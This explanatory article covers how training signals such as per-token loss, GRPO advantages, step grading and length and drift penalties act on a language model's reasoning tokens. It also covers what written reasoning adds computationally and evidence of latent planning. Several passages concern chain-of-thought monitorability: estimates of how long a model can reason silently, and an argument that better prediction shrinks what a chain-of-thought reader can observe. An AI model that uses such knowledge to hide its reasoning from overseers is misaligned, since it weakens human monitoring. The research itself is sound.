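# Does scoring every token hinder reasoning? Training signals and ungraded thinking in language models

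## How training signals reach the tokens a model writes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of a word. To generate text, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the network mostly by feeding it existing text and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make each token that actually came next a little more probable.

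That procedure scores every token. Yet models reason best when they write out long working of their own before they answer, and the training that makes them good at this usually has no written solution to compare the working with. Some researchers conclude that token-by-token scoring hinders reasoning, and have proposed ways for a model to think without it. Others want more scoring of the working, by the step or even by the token. A token that is exempt from one kind of scoring can still change under another, so the dispute is hard to follow without knowing which training signals reach a token.

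A small sum is enough to trace the signals. The question is "What is 3 × 4 + 5?" and the solution reads:

3 × 4 = 12 , 12 + 5 = 17

If each number and sign counts as one token (real systems split text a little differently), the working takes ten tokens and the answer, 17, is the eleventh.

### Scoring against an existing text

Suppose the solution stands on a web page that a developer has collected for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the calculation. At each position the network reads everything up to that point and outputs its probabilities. The training program looks up the probability of the token that really came next and takes minus its natural logarithm:

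per-token loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

If the network gave 12 a probability of 0.9 after "3 × 4 =", the loss there is 0.105; a probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. If it gave the comma only 0.05, because a full stop, a new line or the word "so" would have fit equally well, the loss is 3.0. With the other ten tokens all at 0.9, the eleven losses add up to about 4.05, and the comma accounts for nearly three quarters of that. The average is 0.37. Researchers often report the exponential of this average, called the perplexity, which is about 1.4 here. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average loss.

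During pretraining, the network always predicts from the correct preceding text, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose it gave 7 the highest probability for the fifth token because it added 3 and 4 instead of multiplying them. The loss penalizes the low probability it gave to 12, and the program puts 12, not 7, into the context before scoring the comma. The model therefore never has to continue from its own mistakes.

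Pretraining produces a model that continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", such a model may go on to ask for the capital of Germany. This example comes from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on what developers do to a model after pretraining. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Supervised fine-tuning addresses this problem by continuing the training on pairs of prompts and good responses. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but developers usually apply a loss mask, which excludes chosen tokens from the loss while leaving them in the context. They mask the prompt because they want the model to learn to answer questions rather than predict them.

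Sebastian Raschka, who writes about training language models, gives the example of a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. Without a mask, about 95% of the loss terms would fall on the prompt. In a conversation of several turns, developers can count the loss on only the last reply or on all of the model's replies. The user's turns carry no loss in either case.

Masked tokens still affect learning. The network reads the masked prompt "What is 3 × 4 + 5?", and when it predicts 17 it uses internal vectors it computed at those positions, so the loss on 17 also adjusts the computation there. Developers can mask tokens outside the prompt too. They could mask all ten tokens of working and keep the loss on the answer alone. Some experimenters go further and insert pause tokens, which have no content, carry no loss and only give the network more computation.

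The ten tokens of working are a very short chain of thought, which Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, define as the intermediate tokens a model produces before its final answer. In current reasoning models, a chain of thought can run to many thousands of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning treats it like any other text. A person or another model has already written the working, and the loss compares the network's prediction with the written token at every position.

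### Scoring what the model wrote itself

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete response to the question, called a rollout, before it receives any score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a decision problem in which the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is typically zero until the last token. For the sum, the reward can come from a few lines of code that check whether the final number is 17. A reward that depends only on the final answer or result is called an outcome reward. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made this kind of reward famous in 2025.

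A check such as "is it 17?" has no slope that a training program could follow back into the parameters. The way around this is to act on the probabilities of the tokens that the model happened to sample. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds the whole subject on one expression for the change that a token causes in the parameters:

change ∝ weight × gradient of ln(probability of the token in its context)

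The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more probable. A positive weight raises the token's probability and a negative weight lowers it. The expression also covers everything in the previous few paragraphs, because lowering the per-token loss means moving along the same gradient. In supervised training, someone else supplied the text and every token has a weight of 1, or 0 if it is masked. The kinds of training therefore differ in who wrote the token and what sets its weight. Six cases cover nearly everything developers do to a reasoning token.

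| What happens to the token | Who wrote it | What sets its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a target | A person or another model | It is itself the target, so the weight is 1 |
| Masked out | Anyone | Fixed at 0, though later losses still act through it |
| Credited with the outcome | The model in training | The result of the whole rollout |
| Graded as part of a step | The model in training | The mark that a person or a grading model gives the step after reading it |
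| Scored by a teacher | The model in training | The probability a teacher model gives that very token |
| Charged for length | The model in training | The number of tokens in the rollout |

Developers freely combine these signals. They can reward a rollout for its outcome, penalize its length and score it with a teacher model, then either add the resulting weights or mix them within a single reward.

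### One number for a whole rollout

The outcome case needs working through, since most claims about free or ungraded reasoning rest on it. The method in widest use for reasoning is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and each rollout's reward is measured against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

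Here are four rollouts for the sum, each eleven tokens long.

| Rollout | Text | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 4 = 12 , 12 + 5 = 17 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3 × 4 = 11 , 12 + 5 = 17 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 3 × 4 = 12 , 12 + 5 = 18 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 4 + 5 = 9 , 9 × 3 = 27 | 0 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.5 and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calculates the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts, here four. Software that divides by three would give advantages of ±0.87.) Every token in a rollout then gets that rollout's advantage as its weight.

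Rollout B contains an error, 3 × 4 = 11, but recovers by luck, so the 11 gets +1 like every other token in the rollout. Rollout C multiplies correctly but slips at the very end, so its correct 12 gets −1. Across the group, the 12 after "3 × 4 =" receives +1 from A and −1 from C, which cancel, while the 11 receives +1 from B. This update therefore makes the model slightly more likely to write that 3 × 4 = 11. The effect is an accident of the small sample and averages out, but only over many rollouts, because a model that has written 11 will seldom arrive at 17. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* attributes noisier updates to this sharing of a single number, which it calls reward aliasing.

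A token credited only with the outcome is unjudged in the narrow sense that no one reads it or compares it with a target. Training still raised or lowered the probabilities of all forty-four tokens in the table.

Equal weights also don't produce equal changes in probability. A token whose probability is already 0.99 can barely rise. GRPO also clips its updates, as Lambert explains. Developers often take several small steps on one batch of rollouts, and once a token's probability has moved in the intended direction by more than a set fraction, it gets no further push from that batch. If the fraction is 20%, a token that started at 0.05 gets no further push upward after passing 0.06, but a token that started at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08. Lambert points out that clipping may hold back rare tokens that begin a key step.

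The advantages also depend on how many rollouts in the group are right. If only one of four is right, its tokens get +1.73 and the tokens of the three failures get −0.58 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero, which *MGE-PO* (2026) states as a property of the formula. This is the only case in which pure outcome training leaves the reasoning unchanged.

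Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends, trains a second network to read each unfinished rollout and predict its final reward. When the prediction improves after a token, that token gets a larger advantage than its neighbours, even though the only real reward comes at the end. The network is a kind of reader, but it has learned only from outcomes, so PPO is a borderline case under the definition. This matters less now that methods without such a network dominate, as Yang and colleagues find.

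### When something does read the working

Process supervision grades each reasoning step. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from outcome supervision by which tokens can receive a nonzero reward. Outcome supervision allows one only at the last token, while process supervision allows one at every token that ends a step, such as a line break, and a grading model supplies the value.

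In the sum, the first step ends at the comma and the second ends at the answer. Suppose a grader marks both of A's steps right, both of D's wrong, only the second of B's right, and only the first of C's right. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that normalizes such step rewards across the group, which here turns each right step into +1 and each wrong one into −1. Each token gets the sum of the rewards for its own step and the steps after it, so tokens in the first step of A, B, C and D get +2, 0, 0 and −2. The wrong 11 in B is no longer rewarded and the correct 12 in C is no longer penalized, so the same four rollouts now make the model more likely to write 12 after "3 × 4 =". But someone or something has to grade each step, and Xi and colleagues object to the cost of skilled annotators and to the bias that a grading model can introduce.

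A teacher's score is even more fine-grained. In on-policy distillation, which Lambert discusses alongside reinforcement learning in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, a teacher model evaluates every token of the student's own rollout. Training penalizes the student wherever it gave a token a higher probability than the teacher does. If the student gave the 11 a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.001, that token alone gets a weight of ln(0.001/0.1), or about −4.6.

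### Charging for length

Many developers who rely on the outcome reward to shape reasoning also add a term that reduces the reward for long rollouts, to limit computing costs. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that without such a term, a correct answer receives the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000, and models drift towards longer answers.

Arora and Zanette's version shows how the charge works. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct one earns

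1 − α × S((length − average length) / standard deviation of length)

where the average and the standard deviation come from the correct rollouts to the same question, S is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α, below 1, sets how severe the charge is. Because the charge can never reach 1, a long correct answer still beats a wrong one.

Suppose four rollouts all reach the correct answer, 17, two of them in 11 tokens and two in 33 because they check the result twice. With α at 0.2, the short ones earn a reward of 0.946 and the long ones 0.854. A plain outcome reward would score all four the same, so the model would learn nothing from this group. With the length penalty, GRPO gives the short rollouts an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, the same as if the long ones had been wrong. Lowering α to 0.01 would not shrink these advantages, because GRPO divides by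 the standard deviation of the rewards. Arora and Zanette instead subtract the average reward of the other rollouts and do not divide, which gives advantages of only about ±0.06 when α is 0.2. A small length penalty can therefore affect the same correct reasoning very differently depending on how advantages are computed.

In either case the penalty applies to every token of the long rollouts, including the first "3 × 4 = 12", which also opens the short ones. No grader has read that step, so by the definition above the reasoning is still unjudged, but the penalty still changes it a lot. After only 100 steps of this training, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model used about half as many tokens on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH problems it used 30% fewer tokens and lost one point of accuracy, and on a 2024 competition exam it used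 16% fewer with slightly higher accuracy.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a design that penalizes length more heavily on easy prompts, with ease measured by how many of the model's rollouts succeed. This penalty can be computed from counts alone. The survey also describes DeCS, which penalizes only the redundant tokens that follow those needed to reach the answer. Separating the two kinds of tokens requires examining the text.

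*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before this training, the model averaged 42.3% accuracy and 9,988 tokens per response over six benchmarks. Training with an outcome reward and a length penalty on the whole response cut the average to 5,146 tokens and left accuracy at 42.6%, though accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 83.4% to 79.5%. Adding grades for each step and spreading the penalty unevenly over the steps gave 46.5% accuracy with 4,367 tokens. The step grades seem to account for most of the accuracy gain, because training with them and no length penalty reached 45.7%, while the penalty mainly shortened the responses.

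Length can also affect the training signal without an explicit length penalty. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so that every rollout counts equally. In Lambert's example, two rollouts have the same advantage, but each token gets a gradient of 0.25 in the four-token rollout and 0.14 in the seven-token one. GRPO therefore penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. Other recipes avoid this by dividing by a fixed number.

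### Charging for drift

The definition is harder to apply to a penalty on moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is meant to keep the model from producing nonsense that earns a high reward. The RLHF Book gives repeated text, sudden changes of language, and readable mathematics with wildly wrong answers as examples. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. In practice, the training program runs both models over the rollout and compares the probabilities they give to each token the trained model wrote.

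The version of the penalty in *DeepSeekMath*, as *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, takes the ratio q of the reference model's probability for a token to the current model's, and charges

q − ln(q) − 1

at every position, multiplied by a coefficient β. The charge is zero when the two models agree. If training has raised the 12 from 0.6 to 0.9, it is 0.07 before multiplying. If training has raised the comma from 0.05 to 0.5, it is 1.40. Taking the gradient turns the charge into a weight of −β(1 − q), which for the comma, with β at 0.05, is −0.045. Next to an advantage of ±1 that is a gentle pull, but it acts on every token in every rollout, including those in groups where all the advantages are zero.

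A recipe that combines an outcome reward with a drift penalty still scores reasoning token by token, though only weakly. An earlier version of the model assigns each token a probability given its context, as a teacher model would. These probabilities measure how closely the text resembles the earlier model's writing, not whether its arithmetic is correct. Some recipes add up the drift over the whole rollout and subtract the total from the reward, so that all the tokens share one number again. This changes how the penalty is distributed, but the two models are still compared at every token.

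The strength of the penalty depends on β, and developers have chosen very different values. Xi and colleagues set it at 0.05 for mathematical reasoning in words, 0.3 for their other tasks in words and 0.01 when the model wrote its reasoning as a program. More recently, many developers have set it to zero. As of 2026, The RLHF Book still describes the penalty as standard in training on human preferences, but Lambert sees it disappearing from training where a program can check the answer. The developers of the Chinese open model GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning, and the recipes for Kimi K2 and K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have no reference model. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty when training agents to work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

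Developers of such agents now worry about a different kind of drift. In large training systems, the copy of the model that writes the rollouts and the copy that learns from them diverge. To address this, several recent methods mask the tokens on which the two copies disagree too much, giving those tokens zero weight regardless of what they contributed to the answer.

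## What reasoning before the answer adds

Reasoning tokens help a model partly because writing each one gives it another round of computation. Some problems need more rounds than a model gets if it answers immediately.

### The depth of a single pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of layers. The bottom layer takes in a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of the text. Each layer above computes a new vector at every position from the vectors that the layer below produced at that position and earlier ones. The network then turns the top layer's vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. A model with 60 layers therefore performs 60 rounds of calculation in a row, whether the question has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer question only adds calculations that run in parallel within each round.

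To answer "What is 3 × 4 + 5?" immediately, the model has to multiply in a lower layer and add in a higher one. Models do seem to work this way. *Turbo Connection* (Tang and Lu, 2026) cites an experiment in which models handled the first half of a two-step question in lower layers and the second half in higher ones. If the model writes 12 first, the 12 enters the bottom layer like any other token, and every layer is available for the addition. With 100 written tokens, the longest possible run of dependent calculations grows from 60 rounds to about 6,000.

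In a standard transformer, a result from a high layer can reach a lower layer only as a written token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden-state vector that produces it contains thousands of numbers. Proposals for hidden-state reasoning aim to avoid this bottleneck.

### What written steps make possible

Suppose a model is given the order of five cups in a row and a list of shuffles, and must give the final order. A model that writes before answering can put down the order after each shuffle, and every step is easy because it depends only on the last order and the next shuffle. A model that answers at once could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. That takes 10 rounds for 1,000 shuffles and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would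 need more rounds than the model has layers to carry out.

Complexity theorists conjecture that no fixed number of layers can handle lists of every length. In their terms, they conjecture that the problem lies outside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and all but the NOT gates can take any number of inputs. Such circuits exist for four or fewer cups, so five is the smallest number for which theorists expect this difficulty.

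*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes before answering. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the current results. The table gives these results for an input of n tokens, with running times for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

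| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000) | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any task that needs one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups, but nothing that takes much longer than n² steps |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning within some power of n steps |

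In theory, a few intermediate tokens add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any reasoning problem that a number of tokens logarithmic in the input length would help solve. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates, even if it rounds its internal numbers to a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does.

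In the proofs, the written tokens serve as memory. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, they record the steps of a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols while moving along a tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves, finds the last time the machine was there and reads what it wrote. The tokens have to carry the right information forward, but they don't have to resemble the steps a person would write. Li and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models improved when simply told to think step by step, and even when shown examples with incorrect reasoning. They conclude that the form of a chain of thought may matter as much as its content. But those experiments date from 2022 and tested prompts rather than training.

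These results assume that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and most also assume that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only with log n. For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a slightly modified network and an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which one position reads from others. The advantage of writing out reasoning also depends on unproved conjectures. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The theorems also prove only that suitable parameters exist, so training may not find them.

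The limits also concern inputs of unlimited length. A 60-layer model may well have enough layers to track a thousand shuffles of the cups, if it has learned to combine them in pairs. But no one knows a general way to evaluate a long chain of circuit gates in a few rounds when each gate depends on earlier ones.

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers on four kinds of synthetic problem. Models with very few layers could learn modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel. The other three problems were composing permutations (the cup problem), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. On these, models that answered immediately needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out their working succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

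A model that fails without written working may still have enough layers to solve the problem. Tang and Lu fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to decide whether a string of up to 70 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. It scored 53.78%, barely better than guessing. When they added connections that carry vectors from higher layers at one token to lower layers at the next, it scored 100%. Tang and Lu take this as evidence that a lack of depth limits reasoning. But the problem is in TC⁰, and Li and colleagues found that one layer is enough to solve it. The unmodified model probably had enough layers, and fine-tuning failed to find a way to use them.

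### When longer reasoning helps

Test-time compute is the computation a model does while answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made it a central way to improve reasoning, according to *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs* (Pan, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The theorems show what extra tokens could do for a model that uses them perfectly, but whether a real model gains from them depends a lot on its training.

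*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) examines how longer reasoning affects accuracy in models that process sound. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy collapsed in a model with no special training and fluctuated without clear benefit in one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy instead climbed steadily to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, reached with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The most useful length was very short here, and the model still needed training to benefit from it.

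Models benefit from longer reasoning on mathematics, but they often write more than is useful. In *Stepwise Penalization*, training more than halved the length of the small model's responses while its accuracy rose. This shows that the model didn't need all those tokens, but not that shorter reasoning is better in itself, because the extra training could also have raised accuracy.

Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on five main tasks designed to bring out failures, and some models became less accurate on some of these tasks when they reasoned for longer. The researchers counted a trend only if accuracy changed by more than 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, models kept their high accuracy with longer reasoning. Because the five tasks were chosen to expose the problem, the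 results show that it exists but give little idea of how common it is. It also seems distinct from the older finding that larger models do worse on certain tasks, since accuracy on those tasks fell very little with longer reasoning.

A model can do more computation before it answers without writing any reasoning text. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested this on GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, by telling it to give its final answer as the first token of its reply and appending the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the question as filler. On competition mathematics, the model scored 77.1% with no filler. Ten filler numbers added 2.1 percentage points, a hundred added 9.5 and five hundred added 12.4. A thousand added 11.6, so the gain had levelled off.

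The experimenters supplied the filler, so it can't carry intermediate results from the model's later layers back to its first layer. In a standard transformer, it only gives the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, which apparently helps a great deal with competition problems. But on a numerical test of strategic scheming, ten filler numbers lowered the score by 14.2 points, and on several other tests the effect was close to zero, in some cases because the model already scored almost 100%.

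### Reasoning without writing anything

Researchers often express what a model can do without a chain of thought as a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Researchers who ran Astra on 37 benchmarks without a chain of thought estimate that its horizon on such tasks is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably around 15 to 40 minutes. They note that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

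The estimate is uncertain because much of the test was too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so it is hard to tell from them where it begins to fail. A direct fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with enormous uncertainty. The experimenters then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Dropping the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes. One reader objected that there was no clear justification for assuming total failure on long tasks. In reply, the experimenters varied the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, and the middle estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

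A half-hour horizon also doesn't mean that Astra can silently do most tasks that take a person half an hour. The same fit with the imaginary benchmarks gives a horizon of only about a minute and a half for an 80% success rate. Results also differ widely between tasks. Astra correctly answered 55% of the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, but only 31% of the sudoku problems and 15% of the KenKen problems, which are arithmetic puzzles on a grid. Human time is a loose measure of how many steps a task requires, since a person may spend ten minutes looking up something that a model recalls at once.

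### Better prediction and silent reasoning

Evidence suggests that per-token scoring teaches a model more than the surface of text. This scoring lowers the perplexity of a base model, which is a model after pretraining and before any further training. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that lower base-model perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes of architecture. They studied this ability as an indirect sign of monitorability, meaning how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what a model is doing and why, and they call it an imperfect sign.

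In December 2026, draganover's post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gave further evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the silent ability of the finished models. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written and partly joking summary of the post, reports some of its figures. The estimated silent horizon of an internal OpenAI model is 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50, and the projected horizon is an hour by 2027 if the trend holds. The post also checks the correlation on 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by estimating perplexity on one alignment team's internal code, documents and messages. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, though 25 minutes falls within the separate estimate for Astra.

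Training a model to predict tokens better plausibly also improves its silent reasoning, because writers often leave out steps. If a web page reads "3 × 4 + 5 = 17" with no working, a model can give 17 a high probability only by remembering the sum or by doing both calculations in a single pass. During pretraining it can't generate intermediate steps before it predicts, so the per-token loss rewards it for doing as much useful computation as possible in a fixed number of layers.

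But perplexity is a crude measure of this ability. Suppose training raises the probability of that 17 from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on the token falls by 2.2, but on a page of 1,000 tokens the average loss falls by only 0.0022, and perplexity drops by about 0.2%. A model could get the same drop by learning to spell names better. Two models with nearly equal perplexity may therefore reason very differently. Comparing models is harder still if they split text into tokens of different lengths, because the loss is averaged per token.

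The correlation also does not establish how much of the improvement comes from better prediction. Developers often lower perplexity by training larger models on more text, and larger models tend to have more layers, which would directly extend silent reasoning. Comparing models of identical design at different stages of pretraining would help separate the effect of better prediction from that of additional layers, although the amount of training would still vary with perplexity.

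Astra's results suggest that architecture matters a good deal on its own. The model reportedly runs text through some of its layers repeatedly, which gives it more rounds of calculation per token. According to Barlark, OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend, which makes the model look ordinary. When draganover fitted the trend without Astra, the model landed about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark. Silent reasoning could therefore keep growing even if perplexity stopped improving.

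The correlation also does not show whether token-by-token scoring hinders written reasoning. The models in these comparisons learned to predict text with a per-token loss, so there is no comparison group trained differently.

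## The argument that scoring every token hinders reasoning

Critics of next-token prediction suspect that a model trained to supply one token at a time can only improvise. Their case rests on four premises. The model must commit to each token after a fixed amount of computation. Published text leaves out most of the thinking that produced it, so a model that imitates the text learns conclusions without derivations. Teacher forcing, which always shows the model the correct preceding text, can hide the one hard step. A model trained only on correct text never practises recovering from its own errors.

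Of these complaints, only the two about teacher forcing concern how developers apply the loss. Fixed computation is a property of the network, and missing derivations are a property of the data.

### Committing to a token after a fixed amount of computation

A single pass through a fixed number of layers does have limits, and a sampled token stays in the text. But the argument also depends on the model starting work on a token only when it is about to produce that token. Transformers don't have this restriction. Each position can read vectors computed at earlier positions, so a model could prepare a token well in advance.

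It may seem that training would never teach it to, since the loss at each position scores only the next token. But just as the loss on an answer adjusts the computation on a masked prompt, every later loss adjusts the computation at the earlier positions that its prediction drew on. The computation at position i therefore changes to reduce a sum:

loss at i + loss at i+1 + … + loss at the last position

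In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much the later terms matter by removing them. In their myopic training, the loss at one position can't send gradients into the vectors at earlier positions. The model can still read those vectors, but training now encourages it to put in them only what helps the immediate prediction. If a myopic model predicts as well as an ordinary one, then whatever earlier positions contribute is a by-product of their own predictions, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs. If the myopic model does worse, the ordinary model must have learned to compute things before it needs them, which they call pre-caching.

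The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. A two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers, and at unpredictable moments it has to output a sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. Such a small network struggles to compute all ten at once, but it can easily compute each sine as its number arrives, even though the sine is not yet useful. Across four versions of the task, the ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always output zero would have a loss of 1.26. In one version, the sum was due at only one position in a hundred, and the ordinary model still learned to compute the sines in advance, although it would never need about 90% of them.

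On English text the effect was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The ordinary version had a per-token loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27), and the myopic version had a loss of 3.40 (about 30). A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. So a small model gets most of the benefit of earlier text from breadcrumbs.

The gap widened with model size when the researchers continued training eight Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They take this as a sign that larger models plan in a way that small ones cannot. However, the Pythia models had already had ordinary pretraining, so some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of adapting to myopic training. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, which limits how much long-range planning could help.

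Rhymed verse provides more direct evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They approximated it with a network that is easier to interpret, made of features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed those words to suit "habit". They also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

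The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. The experiment shows that this model sometimes plans a line, but not that it usually does.

Open models plan less consistently. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that in the larger Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the vectors at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced a vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, while the other models almost never did. They relied throughout on the last word of the first line, which is enough to produce a rhyme. Size doesn't fully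 explain the difference, because *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change the rhyme at the line break in Gemma 2 9B but not in the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test for planning. The model's internal representation of a word has to cause the model to write that word later and shape the text leading up to it. The simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", and only models with at least 14 billion parameters were consistently right. Inside the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and switching such features off made "an" less likely. In couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but seldom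 planned far ahead.

A fixed amount of computation per token therefore doesn't prevent a model from planning ahead. The verse experiments can't show that next-token prediction taught the models to plan, because developers had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen models further after pretraining. But the sine task shows that a separate loss at each position can teach a network to prepare for later positions.

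### Text without the thinking behind it

A published proof runs from assumptions to theorem, even if its author guessed the theorem first and worked backwards. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a mismatch between how people write and how models are trained. People typically know their goal before they choose an argument or a phrasing, while training assumes that the model can predict each token from the ones before it. Polished solutions also leave out hesitation and false starts.

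Plenty of text spells out its steps, including textbooks and long forum threads, but much of it gives only the conclusion. From such text, a model sometimes learns to derive the conclusion without writing out the steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and features for Texas were active before it answered. When the researchers replaced those with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The swap shows that the intermediate step mattered, although the model also had a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

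That derivation has only two steps. The best evidence on longer derivations comes from a path-finding puzzle that researchers originally designed to expose a problem with teacher forcing.

### How teacher forcing can hide the hard step

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses a task that is easy to solve but requires looking ahead. In the task's graph, several arms, or separate chains of nodes, lead away from a start node. The model receives all the graph's links in random order, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and must write the path from start to goal.

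Suppose there are five arms of four nodes each, with random numbers as labels. The start is 7, the goal is 61, and the path is:

7 → 23 → 88 → 14 → 61

The other four arms begin with 5, 42, 70 and 96. Nothing about 23 itself shows that it begins the correct arm, but working backwards from 61 makes this easy to see, because the list links 14 to 61, 88 to 14 and 23 to 88.

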